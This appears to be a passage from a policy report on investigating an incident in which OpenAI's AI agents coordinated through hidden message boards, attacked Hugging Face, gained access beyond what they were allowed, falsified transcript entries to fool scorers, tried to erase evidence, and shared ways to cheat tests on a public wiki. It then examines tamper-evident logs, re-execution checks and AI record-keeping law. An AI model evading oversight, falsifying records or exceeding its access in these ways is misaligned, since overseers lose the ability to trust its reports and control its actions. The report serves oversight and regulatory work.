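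Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, and the agents could have passed by just submitting the answers.

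OpenAI had records of similar behavior well before the attack. In May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. After a more serious alert on July 5, OpenAI took the package server offline, fixed some of its weaknesses and resumed cybersecurity testing on July 7.

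Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20, after OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and said the name of OpenAI's package server had appeared in its investigation. A regulator with a full copy of OpenAI's logs on July 17 might also have missed the connection, since Hugging Face's records helped establish it.

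### What the investigators could read

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behavior. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators learned about the records |
|---|---|---|
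| July 29–31 | About 80 at first, then about 285 | They could not yet judge how complete the set was |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | The set contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | The set was nearly complete, but agents had falsified parts of some transcripts |

Each transcript covered one agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators also received 1.2 million entries from the message board, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

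On the second visit, the investigators tested whether the transcripts were complete by taking 100 random messages from the message board and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they could match only three to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity. It then searched for every agent that had used the board during the incident and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

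When the investigators repeated the test on this larger set, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more. They concluded that agents in the set had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Based on the sample alone, missing agents could still have produced up to about 5%. The transcripts contained only a little over 90% of the activity, partly because some ended early and partly because resets of the agents' working environments had erased recent entries.

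A regulator could use the same test on a developer's logs if it had two records of the same activity and chose the sample itself. The test would miss agents that appeared in neither record. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the package server, but agents had also exchanged files on outside services.

The investigators could not read most of this material. If the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Its reports ran to more than a thousand pages and contained errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One report did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious code change as a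 harmless test. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

### Transcripts that the agents falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained false entries. A transcript normally lists each command an agent gives and its result, but in these cases the agent had made the record differ from what the computer did. The falsified entries investigators found were small tests, and the rest of each transcript could still be accurate.

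Some of the false entries were obvious. One command should have returned "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST", and the agent noted in its next reasoning step that the falsification had worked. Agents also discussed their methods on the message board, and their preparations appeared earlier in the transcripts. They showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it.

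The investigators discovered the false entries only on their third visit. An earlier search for deception had missed them. The search that found the 96 cases also missed some, including falsification by the agent that had started the message board, so the true number is probably higher. If the investigators had stopped after the planned two days, they would probably have reported every recorded command as genuine.

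Many agents also wanted to erase earlier entries that showed how they had obtained an answer. Some edited log files they could reach, but this did not affect OpenAI's transcripts, which came from a separate system. The investigators found no case of an agent changing an earlier entry in the transcripts they received. They argue that agents able to hide such changes completely would probably have left some less successful attempts behind. This argument is reasonable, but a protected second copy would have been stronger evidence.

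The investigators also could not rule out changes to the message board. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the server that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages much, because the agents had little reason to do so and the attempts the investigators saw had failed.

A regulator who randomly sampled 50 transcripts would have had about a 97% chance of getting at least one with a false entry, but would still have had to recognize that entry among perhaps millions of tokens. A metadata log would have helped even less, because the times and token counts could have looked normal whatever the computer had done. The regulator would have needed the agents' reasoning or a separate record that the agents could not reach. Tamper-evident logs are meant to address this problem.

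Models' written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to their behavior. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluations of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, found a substantial decline in how much its reasoning can reveal about possible misbehavior. In a September letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked what OpenAI had done to assess whether technical changes to Astra would affect the records of its agents' actions and reasoning. If a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, a developer could keep the complete transcript and still have no record of that reasoning.

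The Decoder reports that METR's study of the four companies documented 44 earlier incidents in which agents knowingly acted against users' intentions, and that some of these agents tried to hide what they had done.

### Missing dates and erased messages

The investigators found no evidence that OpenAI's staff had altered the transcripts, and OpenAI attested that it had not redacted them. But on July 6, as an ordinary security measure, OpenAI replaced the compromised package server with a fresh installation. It told the investigators that this had erased the messages on an earlier board.

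OpenAI's technical report says that on July 5 it took the old installation offline and preserved its storage. Both accounts could be true if the messages disappeared from the working server but survived on the stored copy. A regulator could ask for that copy only if it knew about the replacement. The investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6. OpenAI attested that they were not missing any critical steps in the incident between June 26 and July 6.

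A selection of records can also mislead an outsider even if nobody has altered them. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by looking for signs of the break-in, such as references to Hugging Face. Even if all of them were genuine, they covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. A regulator would do better to specify the search itself and have the developer report how many records matched.

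OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, though almost all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The period excluded both the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. On July 19, agents gained control of a cluster in the company's research environment, which may have given them new opportunities to alter records.

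The investigators agreed to answer seven questions about the agents and their behavior during the incident. They did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behavior had developed in training, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Some questions within their scope also remained unanswered, including why many agents, among them all those identified as the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12.

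They also could not test the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said its own researchers could not use it. That may have been a sensible security measure, but it prevented the kind of rerun that METR wants investigators to be able to do.

### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Critics objected that the company under investigation had chosen the dates, questions and data. Nolan reports that the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford said the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups such as METR rely on the companies' goodwill for future access. Senator Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had provided data for only a limited period and whether the investigators had unrestricted access to the logs for the whole operation.

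OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, so the investigators had to paraphrase other passages. They said OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. They acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced decisions about drafting and redactions.

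OpenAI gave the investigators reasons for the dates. It said a model first gained administrator access to the package server on June 26, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13. The investigators did not check the first claim, but their transcripts supported the second. This date range makes sense for a study of the attack, but it is too narrow for a regulator who wants to know how often agents escape control or falsify records.

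The investigators defended the overall arrangement. They took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, and they described its staff as forthcoming. When they said the early data sets were incomplete, OpenAI gave them more data and time. This greatly improved the investigation, but OpenAI could have refused. Common Dreams quotes two experts who want a federal body with the expertise to investigate serious AI incidents and the power to compel documents and testimony.

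Soon after the investigators published their report, a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective found another case through outside records. For about two months, AI agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits, sharing ways to cheat on tests and hide their behavior. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from web addresses linked to the company, which the researchers took as a sign that its staff had discovered the agents and shut them down.

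OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. The company said the case resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such behavior. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked whether OpenAI knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer. A regulator who received only the package server's records would have had little reason to ask about the wiki. The wiki's edits were public, so the researchers could examine them without OpenAI's permission. If the agents had used only OpenAI's own servers, the researchers would have had no public edits to find.

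## Can tampering with logs be made detectable?

A developer can let an outsider detect later changes to a private log without revealing any of its entries. The method relies on hashes, the short codes that Cankaya and colleagues' gateway computes from network traffic. SHA-256, a common type, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code.

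### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, software computes each entry's hash from that entry and the previous hash. Suppose a log has three entries from March 9, during the 14-day wait. A manager later changes the second entry to name an older model. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original hash covers | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
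| 1. 14:02, account 17, new model | Entry 1 | 7c1f | 7c1f |
| 2. 14:15, account 17, new model (later "older model") | Entry 2 and 7c1f | a90b | d466 |
| 3. 14:31, account 17, new model | Entry 3 and a90b | 3e52 | 81b0 |

The manager did not edit entry 3, but its hash changed because it is computed partly from the hash of entry 2. A verifier who wrote down 3e52 on March 9 would know that someone had altered the log. Deleting an entry would have the same effect.

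A developer that altered its log could use software to recompute the whole chain of hashes, making the altered log as consistent as the original. A verifier without the old hash would not notice the change. The developer therefore has to give the latest hash to an outsider, such as METR's embedded evaluators or a cloud provider, before anyone has a reason to change the log. The developer could also publish the hash, since it doesn't reveal the log's entries.

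An entry has no protection until the next hash leaves the company. If the developer sends one hash a day at midnight, the manager has almost ten hours to alter the entry from 14:15. Sending one every minute would shorten that window and produce only about 17 megabytes of hashes a year.

The developer would normally sign each hash with a secret key, so that it could not later deny having sent the hash. Signature methods can become unsafe while a log is still in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to the newer methods in the first half of 2027. Starting March 15, 2027, Chrome will no longer trust website certificates that depend on one common type of signing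 key, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026).

If someone else could forge a developer's signature, the developer could dismiss an embarrassing hash as a forgery. Giving each hash to two outside parties would make that excuse less believable. The developer could also re-sign its old hashes with a newer method before the old method fails.

### Finding one entry among a billion

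A long hash chain is slow to check because the verifier has to follow it from the entry being checked to the latest hash. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that this might take 800 megabytes of data for a random entry in a log of 80 million. Their alternative, which arranges the hashes in a tree, needed 3 kilobytes.

transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates the tree with four records. Software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two results together to get a single top hash. The developer lodges only the top hash with the outsider.

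To prove that record 3 belongs to the log, the developer supplies the record, the hash of record 4, and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The verifier hashes record 3, combines the result with the hash of record 4, and combines that with the hash for records 1 and 2. If the final hash matches the top hash, record 3 was in the log when the developer lodged the top hash.

The proof needed two extra hashes for four records. Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A tree with 30 levels can hold 2³⁰ records, or about 1.07 billion, so 30 hashes are enough to prove that a record belongs to a log of a billion. At 32 bytes each, those hashes take up less than a kilobyte.

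The verifier sees record 3 but none of the others. Metadata entries follow a predictable pattern, so the developer should add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, the verifier could guess a hidden entry and confirm the guess by comparing hashes.

Computing the hashes takes little processing power. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core. A company running 10,000 jobs a day like the overnight one, with 600 requests each, would log about 70 requests a second.

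A dishonest developer could keep two logs and give a regulator and an evaluator different top hashes. Each log would pass the test for record 3. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the auditors therefore compare the hashes they receive. They also ask for a second kind of proof, which shows that today's tree contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order. This works only if at least one auditor is honest and someone does the checks.

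A verifier may also want every entry of a certain kind, but a developer's selection can be incomplete. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, for example, left out most of the relevant activity. In Crosby and Wallach's tree, each branch can carry labels, such as the names of the models that appear in the entries below it. If the verifier asks for all runs of the new model, the developer has to open every branch labelled with that model but can skip the others. The verifier can then detect an omission by finding a labelled branch that the developer didn't open.

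The labels also let a developer delete old entries, such as staff conversations, on an agreed schedule and prove that it deleted nothing else. But software has to add the labels when it records the entries, and before July 2026 OpenAI had little reason to label entries that mentioned Hugging Face.

### A false entry gets a valid hash

A hash chain or tree can show that nobody changed an entry after the developer lodged the hash, but not that the entry was true or that every event was logged. If an engineer labels capabilities research "safety testing", the log will preserve the false label. A hashed log would also have preserved the command results that OpenAI's agents falsified as they worked. Write-once storage, which brokers have used to prevent anyone from overwriting their records, has the same limit.

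Hashes are more useful against someone who gains control of the log after logging has begun. Suppose a log server sends hashes to an outsider every minute, and an agent breaks into it at three in the afternoon. The agent can write false entries from then on, but it cannot change the morning's entries without being detected. Crosby and Wallach explain that older designs assumed the server could be trusted until an intruder took over. They designed theirs for a log-keeper that might be dishonest from the start, so it needs frequent audits.

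### Running the model again

A verifier can check some entries by repeating the computation. If the log attributes a piece of code to the older model, the verifier can run that model on the recorded prompt in a secure facility and see whether it writes the same code. Rounding differences have made this difficult.

The differences arise because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the software and on how many requests the chip is processing together. A tiny difference in a total can occasionally lead the model to choose a different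 word.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that this apparent randomness mostly comes from conditions a developer can record. When Cankaya kept those conditions the same, repeated runs on Nvidia chips matched down to the last bit, even on different physical chips of the same model. The inference software did not need special settings that would slow it down. To repeat a run, the verifier needs to know:

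1. The model of chip.
2. The exact weights, in the number format the developer used.
3. How the developer split the model among chips.
4. The versions of the software, including any custom code.
5. The batch size, or number of requests the chips processed together, at each step.

The first four rarely change, and the fifth adds one number to the log for each step. The verifier also needs the random seed that the server used to choose among likely words. In Cankaya's tests, the text of the other requests in a batch never affected the result, so the verifier would not normally need to read them. If the server processes some prompts while generating answers to others, the log must also include the lengths of the requests.

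The one exception was software that lets parallel calculations add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, which changes unpredictably from run to run. Cankaya encountered the problem only in certain programs for models with weights compressed to integers, and reports that modern inference software rarely works this way.

The verifier may not need the developer's type of chip either. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In one test with a small model, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched. The developer would not have to store these numbers for every run, because a hash of one result near the end of the computation would reveal almost any earlier difference.

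These results cover inference on Nvidia chips, and a verifier would need to repeat the work for Google's and Amazon's chips. Training is harder to reproduce because more of its software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, though alternatives to that software exist. Cankaya's imitation program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most frontier models. However, repeated runs of several such models on real chips produced matching results.

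Re-running a request could expose a manager who changed "new model" to "older model" in the log, because the older model would probably produce a different output. It would not show who made the request or why. It could also miss a falsified command result. An agent's model receives each result as part of its next input, so if the model received the false result, a re-run with the same input would reproduce the agent's next step exactly. To detect this, the verifier would also have to re-run the command on a copy of the computer as it was at the time.

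### How many entries to check

The verifier can re-run a random sample of entries. If a fraction p of the entries is false, each check has a probability of 1 − p of landing on a true one. The probability that k checks find at least one false entry is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

In Cankaya's example, 0.1% of the entries are false and the verifier checks 3,200 entries. The probability that none of the checks finds a false entry is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, so the verifier has a 96% chance of finding at least one. The result is almost the same whether the log has ten million entries or ten billion.

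Cankaya estimates that, if each request averaged 6,000 tokens and the model used 100 billion weights per token, about three server processors could do the arithmetic for these checks in a day. Imitating the chips' rounding would probably raise that to at least 30. The overnight job's requests averaged 60,000 tokens, so checking 3,200 like them would take about ten times as much work, which is still very little compared with what a cluster of 100,000 AI chips can do.

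Random checks are much less likely to catch a small breach. At 6 million requests a day, a company would log 84 million during a 14-day wait. If it falsely attributed four of the new model's requests to an older model, 3,200 random checks would have about a 0.015% chance of including any of them. Sampling only the requests logged under the new model would miss all four, because they would be logged under the older one.

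The developer also has to lodge the hashes before the verifier picks the sample. Otherwise, the developer could falsify only the entries it knew nobody would check. The verifier can only pick from entries whose hashes have been lodged, so no sample, however large, can include a request that was never logged.

### Signed traffic at Anthropic

By October 2026, Anthropic was signing all of its internal token traffic and had used the signatures to detect one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". It had also built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic calls this work "inference verification". It dropped the original name, "provable inference", because it decided the name suggested too narrow an approach.

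Anthropic undertook the project to protect itself. When it set the goal, it warned that sophisticated attackers might modify a model after training to sabotage the company or make the model serve their own aims. Checking that each output came from the right weights would make such tampering much easier to notice.

The same check could help an outsider establish which model wrote a piece of code during a 14-day wait. But a signature shows only that someone with the key approved the text. Anthropic holds the keys, so its staff could sign a false record to deceive a verifier. Anthropic's October update includes no error rates for the prototype and no plan to let outsiders use it.

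Anthropic could make the signatures more useful to outsiders by sending evaluators hashes of the signed traffic as its systems produce it. Staff who wanted to falsify a record would then have to do so when it was created, before they knew whether anyone would ask about it. Given the glitch, a verifier should probably also expect occasional innocent mismatches.

*Beyond Training* reports that Anthropic and Google already give customers signed reasoning or tool calls from their models. The signatures let the company confirm that the material is unchanged when a customer sends it back, but an outsider cannot use them to verify independently where the text came from.

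### Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs

Two other methods could give outsiders evidence that a particular model produced an output, without handing the weights to the verifier.

| Method | How it works | What the verifier has to trust | Estimated time to readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | A protected part of the processor runs the model and signs a statement of which code it ran | The chip's maker and its resistance to tampering | About 2–3 years |
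| Zero-knowledge proof | Software produces a mathematical proof that a certain model gave the output, without revealing the weights | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | About 5–10 years |

The estimates come from *Beyond Training*. Enclaves are closer to ready because the hardware is already on sale. Google's and Amazon's clouds offer them, and Nvidia has versions for its AI chips. *Beyond Training* surveyed four AI services and found that none offered customers proof that inference had run inside an enclave. It attributes this to the companies' product decisions, not to missing technology.

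Zero-knowledge proofs work for small models, but they add far too much delay and computation to be practical for frontier models. An estimate from September 2026 put practical use five to ten years away, but that may prove too long, since Anthropic released its FlashProve prototype two months later.

If the developer is dishonest, a zero-knowledge proof would be stronger evidence than an enclave, because the developer may control the building that houses the enclave, and staff there could have months to attack the chip. *Beyond Training* rates none of its twenty methods as adequate when the organization running the model has the resources of a state.

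For a 14-day wait, a verifier could start with hashes and re-execution, since neither requires new chips. None of these methods would reveal a run on a server that produced no evidence.

### Finding entries that are missing

To find missing entries, the verifier has to compare the log with a record the developer does not control. Compute accounting does this for a whole cluster, where one server's work is too small to notice. Comparing each server's records hour by hour can reveal much more.

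Suppose a cloud provider has a power meter on every server in the developer's evaluation cluster. On March 9, the meter on one eight-chip server shows that it was busy for 23 hours, but the log entries account for only 17. The missing 48 chip-hours would be too small to notice in a monthly total of 72 million, but six hours is a quarter of that server's day. The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as a crashed job that used power without completing any requests, but the verifier at least knows which server and which hours to ask about.

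The developer should have to submit its log hashes before it sees the meter readings. Otherwise, it could fill the six-hour gap with invented safety tests. It could also run those tests the following week, backdate the results in the log, and pass a check that re-runs them.

A developer could mix unlogged requests with logged ones on a busy server, so that the log has no gaps that look like idle time. Power use would change little, but rounding in the results might reveal the extra requests, because it can depend on batch size. Suppose the log lists 30 requests in a batch, but the chips processed 31. When the verifier re-runs one of the 30 with a batch size of 30, the last digits of the result may not match the original. If they match with a batch size of 31, a request is probably missing from the log.

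This test does not always work. Cankaya found that some neighboring batch sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave identical results. Batch size made no difference when the model was processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. During text generation, identical results became rarer as the text grew longer, so the test would suit long agent sessions best.

A developer could also remove the clue by choosing software that gives the same result for every batch size. The Chinese developer DeepSeek already uses such software for its V4 model to make results easier to reproduce. Cankaya suggests that a rule could instead require software whose rounding depends on the property a verifier wants to check, which for undeclared internal use would be the batch size.

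## What AI law requires developers to keep

Hashes can protect only the log entries that a developer has recorded and kept. Four sets of AI rules might require developers to keep such entries: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the European Union's AI Act, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. They mostly require documents about risk, such as safety policies, assessments and incident reports. A company could produce all of these and still have no record of who used a model last month. The clearest duty to keep logs is in the AI Act, but its logging articles do not apply yet, and AI research is not among the uses they cover.

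| Rule | Internal use | What the developer must keep | How long | Who sees it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Covered | Full text of published documents it has redacted | Five years | State officials receive only summaries of internal-use assessments | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Covered, if the model has a link to New York | The same | Five years | The same | $1 million, then $3 million |
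| AI Act logging articles (from December 2, 2027) | High-risk systems only | Automatic event logs | At least six months | Authorities, on a reasoned request | A share of turnover that depends on the breach |
| Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Partly covered | Documentation of serious incidents | At least five years | The EU's AI Office receives incident reports | Fines under the AI Act |

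### California

SB 53 applies in full to developers that had over $500 million in revenue the year before and have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

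Every three months, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office in writing. Only officials with a specific need to know may see the summaries, and the public cannot get them through a records request.

These summaries would be little help in checking whether a company kept to a 14-day wait. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. If an engineer used a new model on day nine to speed up a data loader, the company could leave that out of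 its summary because it involves no such risk.

SB 53 requires companies to keep only the text they redact. If a company removes trade secrets or other sensitive information from a document it has to publish, it must keep the removed text for five years. The quarterly summaries are confidential, so this duty does not apply to them or to the logs they are based on.

The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A report must give the incident's date, briefly explain what happened and why it qualifies, and state whether it involved internal use. The developer does not have to attach or preserve logs.

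Disputed cases under SB 53 could be hard to settle. One kind of critical incident is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in evaluations designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI's agents falsified transcripts in July 2026 during an evaluation designed to test hacking, so a regulator could argue that the exception did not apply. OpenAI could answer that the false entries investigators found were small tests and did not make a catastrophe more likely. The regulator would need the transcripts to judge that, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to keep them.

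SB 53 can indirectly create a duty to keep usage records. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine, and *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for staff at AI companies, describes the commitments in these frameworks as legally binding. If a developer promised in its framework to keep content logs for a year, deleting them after a month would be a violation. A company could also make its 14-day wait enforceable by including it in the framework.

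But the company decides what to promise. It can weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is also small for a frontier developer. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on computing about every 13 minutes.

Only California's attorney general can sue to collect the fine. Investigators might obtain the company's logs, but only those the company had chosen to keep, so employees may be a better source of evidence. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report violations to the attorney general. Kodama and Chen explain that California's general whistleblower law protects the company's other employees in the state.

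### New York

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will take effect on January 1, 2027. Since an amendment in March 2026, it closely follows SB 53, requiring the same quarterly summaries and applying the same five-year rule to redacted text. It covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme. Developers will need the office's agreement to send their summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California they can set their own reasonable schedule. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California.

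The amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final law also omits the whistleblower protections and third-party audits that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Those audits might have tested whether a company's logs were complete.

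The office may consider additional reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency, and these could lead to better records. It could, for instance, ask when each unreleased model became available to staff, or how many accounts have access. A developer would need usage records to answer accurately, though the office would probably also have to specify how long to keep them.

Companies may hesitate to put much detail in their summaries because the Act appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts reports on internal-use risk from public disclosure, but cites the section on published documents instead of the one that requires the summaries. The office can also share the summaries with other government bodies.

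### The EU's logging articles

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must include events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). They must also support monitoring of the system in use.

Under Article 19, the system's provider must keep any logs it controls for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* gives the same minimum for an organization that uses a system. A developer that used its own high-risk system would have both duties. The provider must also keep the system's documentation for ten years, according to the software company Flux Point Studios.

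A six-month retention period would have been long enough for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced after six weeks of internal use. It would barely have been long enough for GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for about six months before launch. By then, OpenAI could have begun deleting the earliest log entries.

However, neither model was a high-risk system just because it was powerful. The Act applies that label to AI in certain regulated products and to listed uses such as hiring and education. AI research is not on the list. A developer would have to log a tool that ranked its job applicants, but not an agent that rewrote its training code.

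The logging duties have also been delayed. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed them to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

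The law firm VdA notes that the Act's limit on fines depends on the type of infringement. The highest limit, €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, applies to prohibited uses of AI, not to poor record-keeping.

### Does the EU Act cover internal use at all?

The EU AI Act mentions internal use less plainly than SB 53 does. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls the Act's application to internal use an open question, but argues that the Act covers most of it. The Act applies to companies "putting into service" an AI system, which can include supplying a system for their own use in the EU. It might also apply when EU-based staff use a foreign developer's internal system, or when someone in the EU uses that system's output.

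The first of three main objections to this reading is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research replies that a system is in service once staff start using it for real work, so the exemption covers only what happened before then.

The second objection is that another exemption covers systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Apollo Research considers this exemption narrow, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. An AI model that simulates a fruit fly might qualify, but one used to write faster training code for a commercial model probably would not. However, the Act does not define scientific research, and the European Commission could take a broader view.

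The third objection concerns general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Act refers to placing these models "on the market", but not to putting them into service. Its definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Apollo Research relies on Recital 97, which treats a model as on the market once a developer has built it into an AI system. Most internal agents would meet that test because they combine a model with tools and permissions. But this is the weakest step in the argument, because recitals are part of the Act's preamble and can help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them.

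Kwon and Casper also think the Act can cover internal systems put into service for a company's own use, and that the scientific research exemption is narrow. But they are concerned that these boundaries are untested.

Location also matters. If the engineer, the chips and the code from the overnight job were all in California, it is hard to see which of Apollo Research's routes would apply. The connection to the EU would be much clearer if an engineer in Paris ran the same job.

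Even if a court agreed with Apollo Research on every point, the developer would not have to keep logs of the job, because the Act would cover the agent but not as a high-risk system.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way. The European Commission expected signatories to follow the Code from August 2025 and could enforce the underlying rules from August 2026.

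The Code requires developers to track, document and report serious incidents. They have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They have to keep the documentation for at least five years.

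This duty could produce better evidence than California's incident reports, because a report under the Code must identify the root cause and describe the chain of events, which would be hard to do without detailed logs. If an internal agent stole a model's weights, for example, the company would need to know which account the agent used and what it did before the theft. But the duty to document begins with an incident. If the company deleted its logs after a week and discovered the theft after a month, the investigation records it kept for five years would lack the deleted entries.

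Kodama and Chen's guide mentions no general duty to log internal use. Kwon and Casper found a similar difference in the Code's other documents. A developer must write a detailed report on a model when placing it on the market, but the main document for a purely internal system is a high-level safety framework.

### What the regulator cannot see

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps common to these laws, one of which is uncertain scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to describe how it reviews risks before it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A developer might give 50 researchers access to a new model for two weeks and conclude that this use was not extensive. A log of accounts and chip-hours would let a regulator challenge that conclusion, but only if the law also set a threshold.

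The state laws also leave a timing gap, because they require summaries only every quarter and a company can change an internal model or give it new tools at any time. Neither law specifies which changes require an earlier update. A 14-day wait could begin and end between two summaries. Kwon and Casper note that providers under the EU Code must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but the providers decide which changes are material.

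Finally, regulators lack information. New York will require large developers to file a statement every two years listing their owners and contact details, which California does not. The statement will identify the developers but not the models they use internally. Neither state has an independent way to verify the summaries. By contrast, Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear regulators have on-site inspectors with real-time access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit detailed protocols and results before and during trials.

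A law would need to close both of these gaps. If it required companies to keep every internal log for five years but gave regulators no right to inspect them, the logs might be useful only after a whistleblower or an accident prompted an investigation. With a right to inspect but no retention period, regulators could find that a company had few logs left to show them.

### The Justice Department's test

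On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors evaluating compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The guidance calls AI "Super Intelligence", a term that President Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt in September. It defines the term broadly enough to include many ordinary business tools.

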